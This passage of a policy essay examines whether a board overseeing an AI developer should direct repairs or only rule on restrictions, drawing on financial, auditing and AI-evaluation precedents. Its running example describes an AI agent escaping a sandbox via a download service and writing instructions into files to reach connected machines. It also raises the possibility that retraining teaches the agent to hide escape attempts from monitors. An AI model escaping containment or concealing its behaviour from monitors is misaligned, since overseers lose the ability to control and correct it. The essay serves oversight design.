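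### Corporate monitors

American prosecutors use a third arrangement. A company that settles a criminal case with the Justice Department may have to accept an outside monitor, who checks whether it is improving the internal rules and controls meant to prevent further crimes. The monitor can recommend changes but cannot punish the company. The company is under pressure to cooperate because prosecutors can act if it breaks the settlement.

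A settlement can let a company either adopt the specific fix an outside monitor recommends or propose another way to achieve the same end. For example, a monitor at an AI developer might recommend disconnecting the test machines. The developer could answer that its researchers need to download software, and offer a filtered connection with an alarm that stops the test if the agent tries to reach anything else.

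This gives the developer a concrete example of what would be enough, so it has less to guess at than after a bare refusal. It also makes the developer explain why its own idea is as good. But a company that wants its monitor gone may adopt every recommendation without argument, including the ones its engineers know are poor, and the board would then in effect be choosing the method.

The Justice Department narrowed its use of monitors in 2025. *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025) set out how the department's Criminal Division would impose, select and oversee them. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025), the memo limits costs and budgets, requires regular meetings between the company, the monitor and the Criminal Division, and restates the core of earlier policies. According to Mondaq,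 a companion memo reserves monitors for companies that "cannot be expected to implement an effective compliance program" or prevent further misconduct without outside help. It also calls for carefully limited mandates to reduce expense and disruption. The department also began to review whether existing monitors were still needed.

Some of this would suit an AI review board. Regular three-way meetings let the body that can enforce the settlement hear about a disagreement before the company has spent months on a measure the monitor will reject. A limited mandate also makes it harder for a monitor to redesign the whole company.

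The limits could do harm when nobody yet understands the fault. A monitor assigned to check the agent's sandbox might find that the agent had learned during training to look for ways out, but have no mandate or budget to investigate the training. An AI board that used monitors would need a quick way to widen their mandates.

### Who decides when the two sides disagree

The three arrangements differ most in what happens when the overseer and the organisation making the repair cannot agree on the method.

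| Arrangement | Who proposes the fix | What the overseer can require | If they disagree about the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Review Boards | The hospital | Reviews, independent assessments, serious investigation of a treatment | The hospital's view prevails unless it is unreasonable |
| The Fed and Wells Fargo | The bank | Plans on listed subjects, outside reviews, a new plan after each rejection | The Fed's view prevails |
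| Monitors, where the company may offer alternatives | The monitor, then the company | An answer to each recommendation | The prosecutors may have to settle it |

Only the Canadian rule firmly protects the choice of method. The Fed's order did not define an "acceptable" plan or set a deadline for the Fed's reply, and Wells Fargo gave up its right to challenge the order in court when it consented. So the Fed could have rejected every plan except the one it wanted.

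### Direction through repeated rejection

The main weakness of the middle position is that the board can dictate a fix without ordering it, by rejecting every alternative the developer proposes. Suppose the developer of the escaped agent submits a sandbox that allows software downloads, and the board rejects it. The developer adds a filter to the downloads, and the board rejects that too. The developer then moves the downloads to an internal server, but the board rejects this plan because the server is itself connected to the internet. The developer will now propose a sandbox with no connections at all.

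A board that steers the developer by rejecting its proposals has much of the influence of a directing board with fewer of the duties. When the European Commission told Apple how to open up the iPhone, the Commission had to publish its proposed measures, take comments on whether they were feasible, and defend them as proportionate. A board that only rejects proposals doesn't have to do any of this. If the fix fails, the board can also point out that the plan was the developer's.

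Whether this has happened depends on why the board rejects plans, not how many it rejects. A board that returns five plans because none includes a timetable is asking the developer to finish its work, but a board that returns five complete plans because it would have designed the sandbox differently is directing the repair. The Fed's rejections of Wells Fargo's plans look mostly like the first kind, since both parties' staff described the plans as incomplete. But Fox Business' *Fed rejects Wells Fargo's reform plan, growth cap to stay in place* noted that the Fed's exact objections were unclear. "Stronger checks on management" could describe a gap in the plan or a particular structure that the Fed wanted. Without the correspondence, outsiders can't tell how much of the final plan came from the Fed.

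The Canadian rule would prevent most direction of this kind, because the board would have to accept any reasonable method. A reasonable plan may still fail, but Review Boards can accept this risk because approving a treatment does not oblige them to release the patient. If a doctor's reasonable plan leaves Mazzei as dangerous as before, he stays in hospital. An AI board could likewise approve a filtered connection that it would not have chosen, and keep the agent offline until tests showed that the filter worked. The Fed's order also separated the two decisions, since approving the plans was only one step towards lifting the cap.

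Once a board can wait for results, it has less reason to insist on its favourite plan, or to approve plans at all. Early approval still saves the developer from building something that could never pass. Approval matters more when the repair could itself do damage. For example, retraining the agent might teach it to hide its escape attempts from the monitors, and the board would want to discuss that risk before the training began.

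A charter could make hidden direction harder by requiring the board to connect every objection to a condition it had already published, raise all its objections to a plan at once, and reply by a fixed date. After a second or third rejection, the developer could ask an outside referee to decide whether its plan was reasonable. But a developer could use these rules to wear the board down with poor plans. Wells Fargo's record suggests that companies will submit poor plans even when this prolongs their restriction. The board should therefore be free to return an incomplete plan without a full review and without starting the deadline for its reply.

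If a developer still cannot produce an adequate plan, the board should probably order a fix openly rather than keep hinting at one. The developer would then know what the board wanted and could challenge it, and the public would know who had chosen the fix. A charter that allowed this would let the board direct fixes, but only as a last resort, after the developer had a fair chance to propose its own.

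## Does prescribing a fix bias the board's later judgement?

A board that orders a fix, even as a last resort, will later have to decide whether the fix worked. Suppose it orders the developer of the escaped agent to disconnect its test machines from every outside network and retrain the agent. The developer takes three months to do this. Outside testers then run the agent 10,000 times. It never reaches the internet, but in four runs it writes odd instructions into files that staff might later copy to a connected machine.

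The board could treat those four runs as attempted escapes and keep the agent offline, or dismiss them as noise and release it. If it keeps the agent offline, it has to tell the developer that three months of obedience were not enough and admit publicly that it chose an inadequate repair. Dismissing the runs as noise avoids both. This can affect the decision even if every member is honest, because members only have to demand slightly stronger evidence of failure than they would have if the developer had chosen the repair.

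Even without pride, a board's assumptions about the problem can bias its later tests. A board that orders an agent disconnected from the network probably believes the agent would escape through the network. It may then plan its tests around the same belief and check the network more carefully than the files. Outsiders could make this mistake too, but they would be less likely to start from the board's belief.

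A board that only rules on restrictions also reviews its own decisions, and lifting a restriction early might look like admitting it was excessive. But that bias would tend to keep the agent offline. A board that has also chosen the fix has a reason to find the agent safe to release, and releasing an unsafe agent is a more dangerous mistake than keeping a safe one offline.

### Where other fields draw the line

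Section 201 of America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and running internal audits. Congress passed the act in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, wrote the detailed rules in 2003, basing them largely on the principles that auditors cannot act as the client's management, audit their own work or act as the client's advocate.

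An accounting firm that keeps a client's books and then finds a mistake in them during the audit may prefer to stay quiet, because it could lose the bookkeeping contract or be sued if it reports the mistake. An auditor that designed the client's accounting software would be in a similar position if the software produced false figures. But the SEC lets auditors assess the controls of a system that somebody else is designing or installing, and recommend improvements to management. They may also advise on actuarial methods and assumptions, as long as they do not produce the valuation.

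Credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, face a stricter rule. Critics alleged that agencies had told banks how to assemble pools of loans to earn a desired grade, then awarded that grade. In 2009 the SEC adopted Rule 17g-5(c)(5), which it described as a ban on an agency "rating its own work". The rule bars an agency from rating a borrower or security if the agency or an affiliate has made recommendations about the borrower's or issuer's structure, assets, debts or activities.

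A rating agency may still explain a disappointing result. It can tell a bank that, according to its model, too many of the loans come from one region for the grade the bank wants, but it cannot recommend how to change the mix. If the bank changes the pool, the agency runs it through the model as if it were a new deal. Some people wanted to ban even this feedback, but the SEC refused, partly because investors look for securities with particular grades and might not buy any that fell short.

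In practice, feedback can come close to a recommendation, since a bank told that it has too many loans from one region can guess what to do about it. The SEC conceded that the line between the two "may be hard to draw in some cases", according to a legal commentary published by Mondaq (2009). It answered in part that agencies that publish their methods clearly will have less to explain in private.

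Under the SEC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a rating agency may take fees from the companies it rates, and sell them other services, if it discloses and manages the conflict. But the SEC concluded that an agency cannot effectively manage the conflict between advising on a security and rating it.

The strictest rules apply to firms that certify management systems, the procedures a company uses to control matters such as quality or information security. These rules are in the international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1, reproduced in Standards Malaysia's *Conformity assessment* (2017). An auditor who finds a fault must identify the requirement it breaks and set out the evidence, but may not suggest the cause or the solution. The client analyses the cause and proposes a correction. The certifier then decides whether both are acceptable and verifies that the correction works. Certifiers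 may explain what a requirement means and share general good practice, but they may not offer solutions tailored to the client. Anyone who has worked as a consultant on a client's system should not audit it for at least two years afterwards.

The EU's AI Act has a broader ban for notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether certain high-risk AI systems meet the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 31* bars these bodies and their assessors from taking part directly in designing or developing high-risk systems. They must also avoid any activity that might conflict with their independent judgement, particularly consultancy. The article does not define consultancy, so it gives an assessor who wants to describe a fault in detail less guidance than the ISO standard does.

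Another EU law almost reverses the ISO rule. The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. According to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, auditors must not have sold the platform any services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for the next 12. But if their opinion is not positive, they have to recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform can take other measures if it justifies them. One firm may audit the same platform for up to ten years in a row, so it could easily end up assessing a measure it recommended.

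The table shows what each set of rules lets a reviewer do about a fault.

| Reviewer | Explain the cause? | Recommend a particular fix? | Build the fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company auditors | Yes | Yes, for internal controls | No |
| US credit-rating agencies | Yes | No | No |
| ISO certifiers | No | No | No |
| Notified bodies under the AI Act | Not specified | Probably not, since consultancy is banned | No |
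| Platform auditors under the Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes, they must | No |

All five prevent a reviewer from approving a fix it built, but they differ on whether it may recommend one. Even under the lenient rules, the organisation under review still makes the decision, because a company can reject its auditor's advice and a platform can choose a different measure. A directing board would make that decision itself and then judge the result.

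### How much a board can explain

The credit-rating rule is probably the best model for a board that wants to help without designing the fix. The board could tell the developer that the agent escaped through a software-download service, but would not recommend closing the service.

Under the ISO rule, the board could not suggest that the download service was to blame. The rule has some merit, because a developer that receives a diagnosis may stop looking for other causes, and a board that offers one may later defend it as stubbornly as it would defend a repair. But withholding a diagnosis is hard to justify when the fault is dangerous. If the board's investigators already know how the agent got out, the developer wastes time finding out for itself while other agents may be using the same route. The ISO standard makes a partial exception for urgent cases, requiring an audit team that sees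 signs of an immediate and significant risk to report it to the client.

Reviewers can also keep too much distance. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) examined most of the first audit reports under the Digital Services Act, which 19 companies published at the end of 2024. The accounting firm EY audited Facebook and agreed in its contract not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Its audit criteria were the text of the law and, where available, Facebook's own definitions of the vague terms. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook counted seven or more violations in a year as frequent. Holznagel found no case where EY told Facebook that a definition was inadequate. EY also gave no conclusion on 14 provisions because the European Commission was investigating Facebook's compliance.

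The consulting firm FTI, which audited X, was less cautious. It assessed X's handling of major risks even though the Commission was investigating the same subject, and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust risk assessments. It also tested the readability of X's terms and conditions against a stated benchmark. FTI found many more problems than the other auditors, although Holznagel acknowledges that this may be because X complied less.

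EY avoided designing anything for Facebook, but it let Facebook help set the standard for its own audit. An AI review board would make the same mistake if it let the developer define "escape". The developer might count only runs in which the agent reached the internet, and the board would never see the four suspicious files. A board has to decide for itself what counts as success, even if it leaves the repair entirely to the developer.

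### Proposals for auditing AI developers

Recent proposals for auditing AI companies combine the ban on self-review with the demand for useful advice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for a strict boundary between checking a developer's claims and other work such as consulting, limits on the other services auditors may sell, and cooling-off periods when people move between developers and auditors. But they also want each audit report to recommend how the developer should fix any problems. An auditor following this advice might recommend a new sandbox in one report and assess it in the next.

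Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, give assessors a larger advisory role. They prefer outside assessors because company insiders have conflicts of interest, but they also include "concrete recommendations for improvement" among their five design requirements. They see assurance as a constructive process throughout a system's life, unlike an audit that looks for violations afterwards. They tried their framework on a document-tagging tool and a system for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The results suggest that the framework is usable and finds real problems. The trials were not designed to show whether assessors later go easy on a system that has followed their recommendations.

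California's new verification organisations are in the same position. Specific recommendations from them would break the ISO rule but be normal under the Digital Services Act.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a safeguard for audits in general that would also help with self-review. Auditors would record their questions, measurements and criteria for success before they knew the results, as scientists do when they preregister an experiment. If the board had written down in advance that any attempt to pass instructions through files counted as an escape, it could not have dismissed the four runs as noise. This takes almost no effort, but it works only for failures the board has thought of, and a board that believes the network is the only way out may not consider escapes through files.

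### How strong the evidence is

These rules show that regulators in several fields take self-review seriously, but they are weak evidence of how much it distorts judgement. When the SEC explained the credit-rating ban, it cited a law professor's testimony to Congress and its own belief that agencies could not remain objective about their own work. It did not estimate how many ratings had been too generous for this reason. Its case against bookkeeping by auditors was partly about appearances, because it questioned both whether an accountant could check their own firm's bookkeeping objectively and whether a reasonable investor would believe they could.

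The American rules were also written for businesses that sell advice. An accounting firm that criticises its own software may lose a customer. When the SEC extended the rating ban to advice from an agency's affiliates, it reasoned that an affiliate's profits would depend on clients getting the ratings they wanted. A public review board would have no such income. Its members might still be reluctant to admit a mistake, afraid of blame, or blind to faults in their own assumptions, but there is no reason to expect these pressures to be as strong without a financial interest.

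Comparing organisations that review their own work with those that do not will rarely show why their judgements differ. If garages that test and repair cars pass more vehicles in emissions tests than garages that only test, the mechanics may be defending their own repairs or trying to keep their customers, or the repairs may be better. Audits are similarly hard to compare, because companies that buy a lot of advice from their auditors may differ in other ways from companies that buy none.

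A government planning a review board could test the bias more directly. It could ask several panels of engineers to choose between two repairs for an escaped agent, and tell other panels that the developer had made the choice. All the panels would then receive the same ambiguous test results and decide whether to release the agent. If the panels that had chosen the repair released the agent more often, the difference would be a fair measure of the bias, unaffected by fees. The experiment would leave out the public embarrassment that a real board faces, so it would probably understate the bias.

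### Supervisors that do both

Supporters of letting a board direct fixes can point out that many respected institutions require changes and later review them, and that governments would presumably have noticed if this made the institutions useless. Research ethics committees routinely ask scientists to change a study before approving it, and may review the same study again while it is running. American regulators can write a nursing home's plan of correction and then check whether the home has complied. The European Commission specifies how Apple must open up the iPhone and enforces those requirements.

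There are also good reasons to combine the two jobs. The people who chose a repair know the fault well and know which parts of the repair they were least sure about. They also have a strong reason to catch a failure before release. Finding a leak in its sandbox during testing would cause the board some embarrassment, but if it releases the agent and the agent attacks another company, the board may not survive. This should make members more careful, at least where a failure would quickly become public. The incentive is much weaker for faults that would take years to appear or that nobody could trace to the repair.

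The examples are less reassuring than they first appear. An ethics committee usually judges whether a study is acceptable and seldom has to decide whether a technical repair it designed has worked. The Federal Reserve kept Wells Fargo under a growth cap for years after receiving the bank's first plans, which shows that a supervisor can approve a plan and remain strict about the results. But Wells Fargo wrote the plans, and the order also required outside reviews. A nursing-home inspector can see whether the heating works, but a board judging a fix from four odd files in 10,000 runs has much more room for wishful thinking.

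The Boeing 737 MAX is a more worrying case, because the FAA relied on its new instructions for pilots until the second crash. This is consistent with self-review bias, since grounding the aircraft earlier would have meant admitting that the instructions were inadequate. But the FAA may simply have misjudged the danger, and a regulator with no stake in the instructions could have made the same mistake.

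### A separate panel to check the fix

One remedy is to have one panel choose the fix and another decide whether it worked. ISO certifiers already separate some of these tasks. Under the standard reproduced by Standards Malaysia, the people who audit a client cannot decide whether to grant, suspend or restore its certificate, and people with no earlier involvement must decide appeals. A member of the audit team usually checks whether the client's correction worked, but that is less of a problem because the auditors were not allowed to suggest the correction.

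It matters how separate the panels are. Some rating agencies argued that an affiliate could advise a client while the agency rated that client, as long as barriers stopped information from passing between them. The SEC disagreed, because the same owners would control both businesses and profit from the advice. Two panels of one review board would not share profits, but they might share a chair, budget and reputation. If the second panel found that the first had ordered a useless fix, the public would blame the whole board.

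In the Fable 5 case, one part of the Commerce Department may have tested a fix that another part requested. CAISI, which tested the new classifier, belongs to the department, but it is still unclear whether officials there asked for that classifier. If they did, CAISI's testers may still have been objective, but outsiders would have more reason to trust the result if the testers had answered to someone else.

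A useful second panel would therefore need members whom the first panel did not choose, and its own staff or outside testers. It should have the logs and a full description of the fault, and plan its tests before it hears why the first panel expects the repair to work. It could then question the first panel about the facts. Its decision would also have to be binding. If the first panel could overrule it, the developer and the first panel would both have a reason to press for release.

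This arrangement has drawbacks. The second panel has to learn a complicated system while the agent stays offline, and few people are qualified to sit on either panel. Brundage and colleagues consider the pool of experts so small that auditors may need to subcontract narrow tasks to recent employees of AI companies. The two panels may also rely too much on each other. The first might order a hasty repair because it expects the second to catch mistakes, and the second might approve the repair because it trusts the first panel's knowledge.

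The developer might also have a fair complaint if it carried out the first panel's order exactly and the second panel rejected the result. The agent should still stay offline, because following the order does not guarantee that the agent is safe. But the developer should not be fined for the failure, and should be free to propose its own repair next.

Repeating only the most important tests would cost less than convening a full second panel. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a body overseeing auditors could check their quality by giving a separate auditor the same access and having it repeat the audit. A review board could do the same when it has approved a developer's plan, since it has less of a stake in a plan it did not write. A full second panel is easier to justify when the board has ordered a particular fix and the results are open to interpretation. The second panel need not delay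 an emergency order. The first panel could have the test machines disconnected the same day, and the second could start work while the developer retrains the agent.

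## Can a board that only rules stay independent?

A board that never chooses a fix avoids having to review its own choices, but it can lose its independence in other ways. It may know only what the developer tells it, hesitate to use its power to restrict because that seems too drastic, or use that power to bargain for things unrelated to the fault. The result is usually called capture, meaning that an overseer drifts towards the interests of those it oversees. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

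### Relying on the developer's account

Suppose the developer of the escaped agent tells a board that only rules on restrictions that the agent got out through a software-download service, that engineers have closed the service, and that 10,000 test runs have passed without an escape. The developer chose which logs to hand over, which engineers would answer questions and how to run the tests. A board that never looks into repairs can check whether this account is consistent, but it will struggle to notice a cause or a better repair that the developer has left out, perhaps by mistake.

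In July and August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent a researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The evaluators found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI later told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the patches, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. A board relying on this review would have had only OpenAI's word for the repairs.

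The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack was also limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the three researchers had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that the researchers had too much material to read and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they trusted less than a human's.

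### What "employee-like access" turned out to mean

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that the industry must improve its most powerful models more slowly. As a first step, he committed his company to letting outside evaluators work there permanently with the same access as employees. He also wanted them to be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised "employee-like access" too.

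On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes their terms at length.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | Six people for four months; can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
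| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run; narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

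ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the task. The list includes source code, training data and monitoring systems, which is more access than most outsiders have had. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions.

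The assessors still have far less access than an employee. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves individual members of the assessors' teams. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out, and for a review board this may be the most serious gap.

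OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the list. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, especially as no law required OpenAI to let anyone in. But Anthropic had no standards to follow either, and in October it gave METR broader terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question. Anthropic gives newer evaluators much narrower terms, and those on its lowest tier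 need its approval to publish.

Even these terms were negotiated and could have turned out differently. As late as October 5, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a reprint of a Reuters report. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over full reports. A review board would be much better off if its charter guaranteed access to logs, messages and staff, because negotiating for access would delay a ruling on a dangerous agent.

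More access helps some tests more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditors' size, how far they could see inside a model and how many questions they could ask it. Seeing inside the model was decisive when the auditor had to detect that a developer had replaced the model's real answer with another. But when the auditor had to measure whether a model treated two groups differently, asking more questions and using a larger auditor helped more than seeing inside. So a board that could not see inside a model might sometimes compensate with extra testing. However, those two experiments used small, simple models, and testing would not show a board what engineers had written to each other about a fault.

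### Pressure to stay on good terms

At a California Senate hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous said that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them, Jefferson Public Radio reported. METR lives on donations and support from public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. It depends on the laboratories for access rather than money, and without access it would have much less to evaluate.

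Other evaluators also have commercial ties. Anthropic chose Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

Outsiders can see some of developers' influence over published findings. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face attack, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary of Reuters reporting. The researchers said their main findings remained intact, but a change of tone could still affect how worried a board is.

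There is also evidence that evaluators can criticise a laboratory and keep their access. In May 2026, a review by METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it has given any evaluator. This is only one case, and outsiders cannot count the criticisms that evaluators soften before they publish.

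A review board would feel this pressure less if the law required developers to cooperate with it, and more if a developer had set it up by contract, since the developer could let the contract expire.

### Turning evaluators into supervisors

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that bank supervision works because of three things that Amodei's plan leaves out. The bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it disagrees with. The supervisor has agreed steps for escalating a concern, from a question to a warning to an order. The supervisor can also act, for example by blocking a dividend or freezing a product.

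They propose adding all three to the embedded teams. The laboratories would pay into a common fund run by an independent body. A team with a concern would take it to a named senior person, then the company's board, then the independent body, with a time limit at each stage. A person who does not report to the chief executive could stop any action on a short, published list: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability level, or letting agents operate outside a sandbox.

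This would be a ruling-only arrangement, since the list contains things to stop and no repairs to order. The proposal's main weakness is that it begins with a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory could withdraw or move its work abroad if a stop might set it back years, and they expect durable oversight to need legislation. The independent body does not exist yet. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision records they recommend.

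### FINMA and Credit Suisse

Money, staff and escalating powers may still not be enough. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had all of these when it supervised Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two large global banks. After years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew their money so fast that on March 19, 2023 the authorities arranged an emergency takeover by the other large bank, UBS.

FINMA (2023) reports that it conducted 108 on-site reviews of the bank between 2018 and 2022 and found 382 points that needed action, 113 of them posing a high or critical risk. From 2012, it issued nine reprimands and completed eleven enforcement proceedings against the bank. It imposed extra capital requirements, restricted some of the bank's business, and intervened in the bank's governance and pay. FINMA concludes that it exhausted its legal powers. It wants a "Senior Managers Regime" for holding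 executives responsible and the power to impose fines.

A parliamentary inquiry was more critical, finding that FINMA repeated some demands for years but rarely turned them into formal orders, which would have been easier to enforce, according to the summary published by the Swiss Parliament. In its press release (Swiss Parliament, 2024), the inquiry also regretted that FINMA did not withdraw its recognition that the bank could guarantee proper business conduct, a basic requirement for running a Swiss bank. But the inquiry blamed the crisis on the bank's managers and directors, who had defied many of FINMA's interventions, and found that no misconduct by the authorities had caused it.

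FINMA and the inquiry disagree less than they seem to, because a regulator can use every power it considers usable and still leave the most drastic one unused. FINMA may have feared that publicly declaring Credit Suisse unfit would start the bank run it wanted to prevent, though this is a guess. An AI review board could face the same difficulty if its only options were to leave a model alone or shut it down. If thousands of hospitals and businesses relied on the model, the board would be tempted to send another letter instead of shutting it down.

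The case is weak evidence for letting a board direct fixes, because FINMA could already order the bank to change many things and the bank's problems continued. It is better evidence for giving a board restrictions of varying severity. A board that only rules could first ban the agent for new customers, then cut off its internet access, then confine it to the developer's own machines, and finally shut it down. With these options, the board would be more likely to impose a small restriction early, and the developer would be more likely to believe that a larger one would follow.

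FINMA's experience is also relevant to the problem of relying on the developer's account. From at least 2015, it regularly asked Credit Suisse to report important developments without waiting for questions, but the bank did not comply. When FINMA had an audit firm check how the group's main company valued its subsidiaries, the firm twice found the valuations substantially too high.

### Trading approval for something else

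In 2017 FINMA gave the same company a concession known as the regulatory filter, which protected its reported capital from a change in the accounting rules for subsidiaries. FINMA expected the filter to be worth about 8 billion Swiss francs, but it was worth 15.3 billion when the company first applied it at the end of 2019. Without it, the company's capital ratio would have fallen to 5% by the third quarter of 2022, well below the legal minimum. The inquiry concluded that the filter had concealed the company's real condition and let it avoid raising capital when doing so might still have been easier.

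FINMA told the inquiry that Credit Suisse had demanded the filter in return for accepting another change to the capital rules that FINMA wanted. The inquiry found no evidence to confirm this. FINMA (2024) later said it understood the criticism of how it had implemented the filter. If its account of the deal is right, FINMA secured one improvement by making a concession whose consequences were much worse than it had expected.

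A ruling-only board could make similar trades, because it controls something the developer badly wants. Unless its charter requires it to say what would satisfy it, outsiders cannot tell whether it is asking for proof of safety or seeking benefits for itself. The developer of the escaped agent might offer researchers, computing power or early access to its next model, much as Anthropic made wider promises when it repaired Fable 5. Early access would especially tempt a board short of information, which might accept weaker evidence about this agent to see the next model sooner.

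A directing board could make the same trade, and could hide it more easily by writing the concession into the fix. For either kind of board, the charter could require each condition to address the fault behind the restriction, and forbid the board to accept anything for its own use in return for a ruling.

### What the safeguards cost

Most of the proposed safeguards would help a board of either kind, but some matter more if the board also directs fixes.

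| Safeguard | What it prevents | Main cost | Does a directing board need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled or state funding | One developer cutting off the money | Companies may leave a voluntary fund; politicians may cut a state budget | Yes, equally |
| State assignment of evaluators | Developers picking lenient evaluators | Officials may choose people who lack the right skills | Yes, equally |
| Fixed terms | Dismissal after an unpopular ruling | Weak members are hard to remove | Yes, equally |
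| Cooling-off periods | Rulings that favour a future employer | Fewer experts will take the job | Yes, and more, since its staff work closely with the developer's engineers |
| Published reasons | Hidden trades and arbitrary refusals | Extra work, and some risk of exposing weaknesses to attackers | Yes, for its orders as well as its rulings |
| Appeal | Unfair or mistaken decisions | Delay, and perhaps more timid rulings | Yes, and more, since a bad order can damage a system |
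| Technical staff | Dependence on the developer's account | High salaries and scarce recruits | Yes, and more of them |

Secure funding is probably the most urgent safeguard, because a board that runs out of money cannot use any of the others. Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that pays for its Oversight Board. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Board maintains that this has not compromised its independence but still recommends an industry-wide fund. A common fund would stop any one company from punishing the board by withholding money, although with only a handful of large developers paying into it, two or three could still do so together.

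State funding has its own risks. The Swiss inquiry found that political pressure on FINMA had increased and that relations between its chair and the finance minister had worsened. The chair resigned at the end of 2020, midway through a second term. A fixed term protects an overseer from dismissal but does little to stop ministers from pressuring one into resigning.

California's expert panel suggested that the state assign evaluators. An assigned auditor has less reason to please the company, since the company cannot choose it again. But the company might still pay the auditor. The panel also proposed a surcharge on the fees companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing project, so it evidently expected companies to go on paying. Swiss banks, by contrast, choose and pay their audit firms, and the inquiry calls for better rules on overseeing those firms.

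Cooling-off periods are hard to arrange because the field is small and many of its experts have worked for a laboratory or will later. To protect their secrets, laboratories have also considered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would make matters worse, because an evaluator with only one client has a strong reason not to offend it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would let a supervisor impose a short emergency stop, which only the independent body could extend, and would give the developer a fast appeal. This would limit the harm from a mistaken stop without making the supervisor wait for permission while an agent was attacking someone. They also want the supervisor to record its decisions not to act, and someone else to review them. This takes little work and directly addresses the criticism of FINMA. A board that had to explain each year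 why it was repeating a demand instead of enforcing it would find it harder to leave the problem unresolved.

Technical staff are the most expensive safeguard. FINMA had about 40 full-time staff positions for supervising Credit Suisse and UBS, and still faced questions about how much its supervision had achieved. An AI board would need enough engineers to reconstruct how the agent escaped, question the developer's staff without a company representative present, and run its own tests. The board should also let its engineers study possible repairs, even if it cannot order one. Engineers who have tried to design a better sandbox are more likely to notice what is missing from the developer's.

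## What does a veto obtain, and what must a board know to do better?

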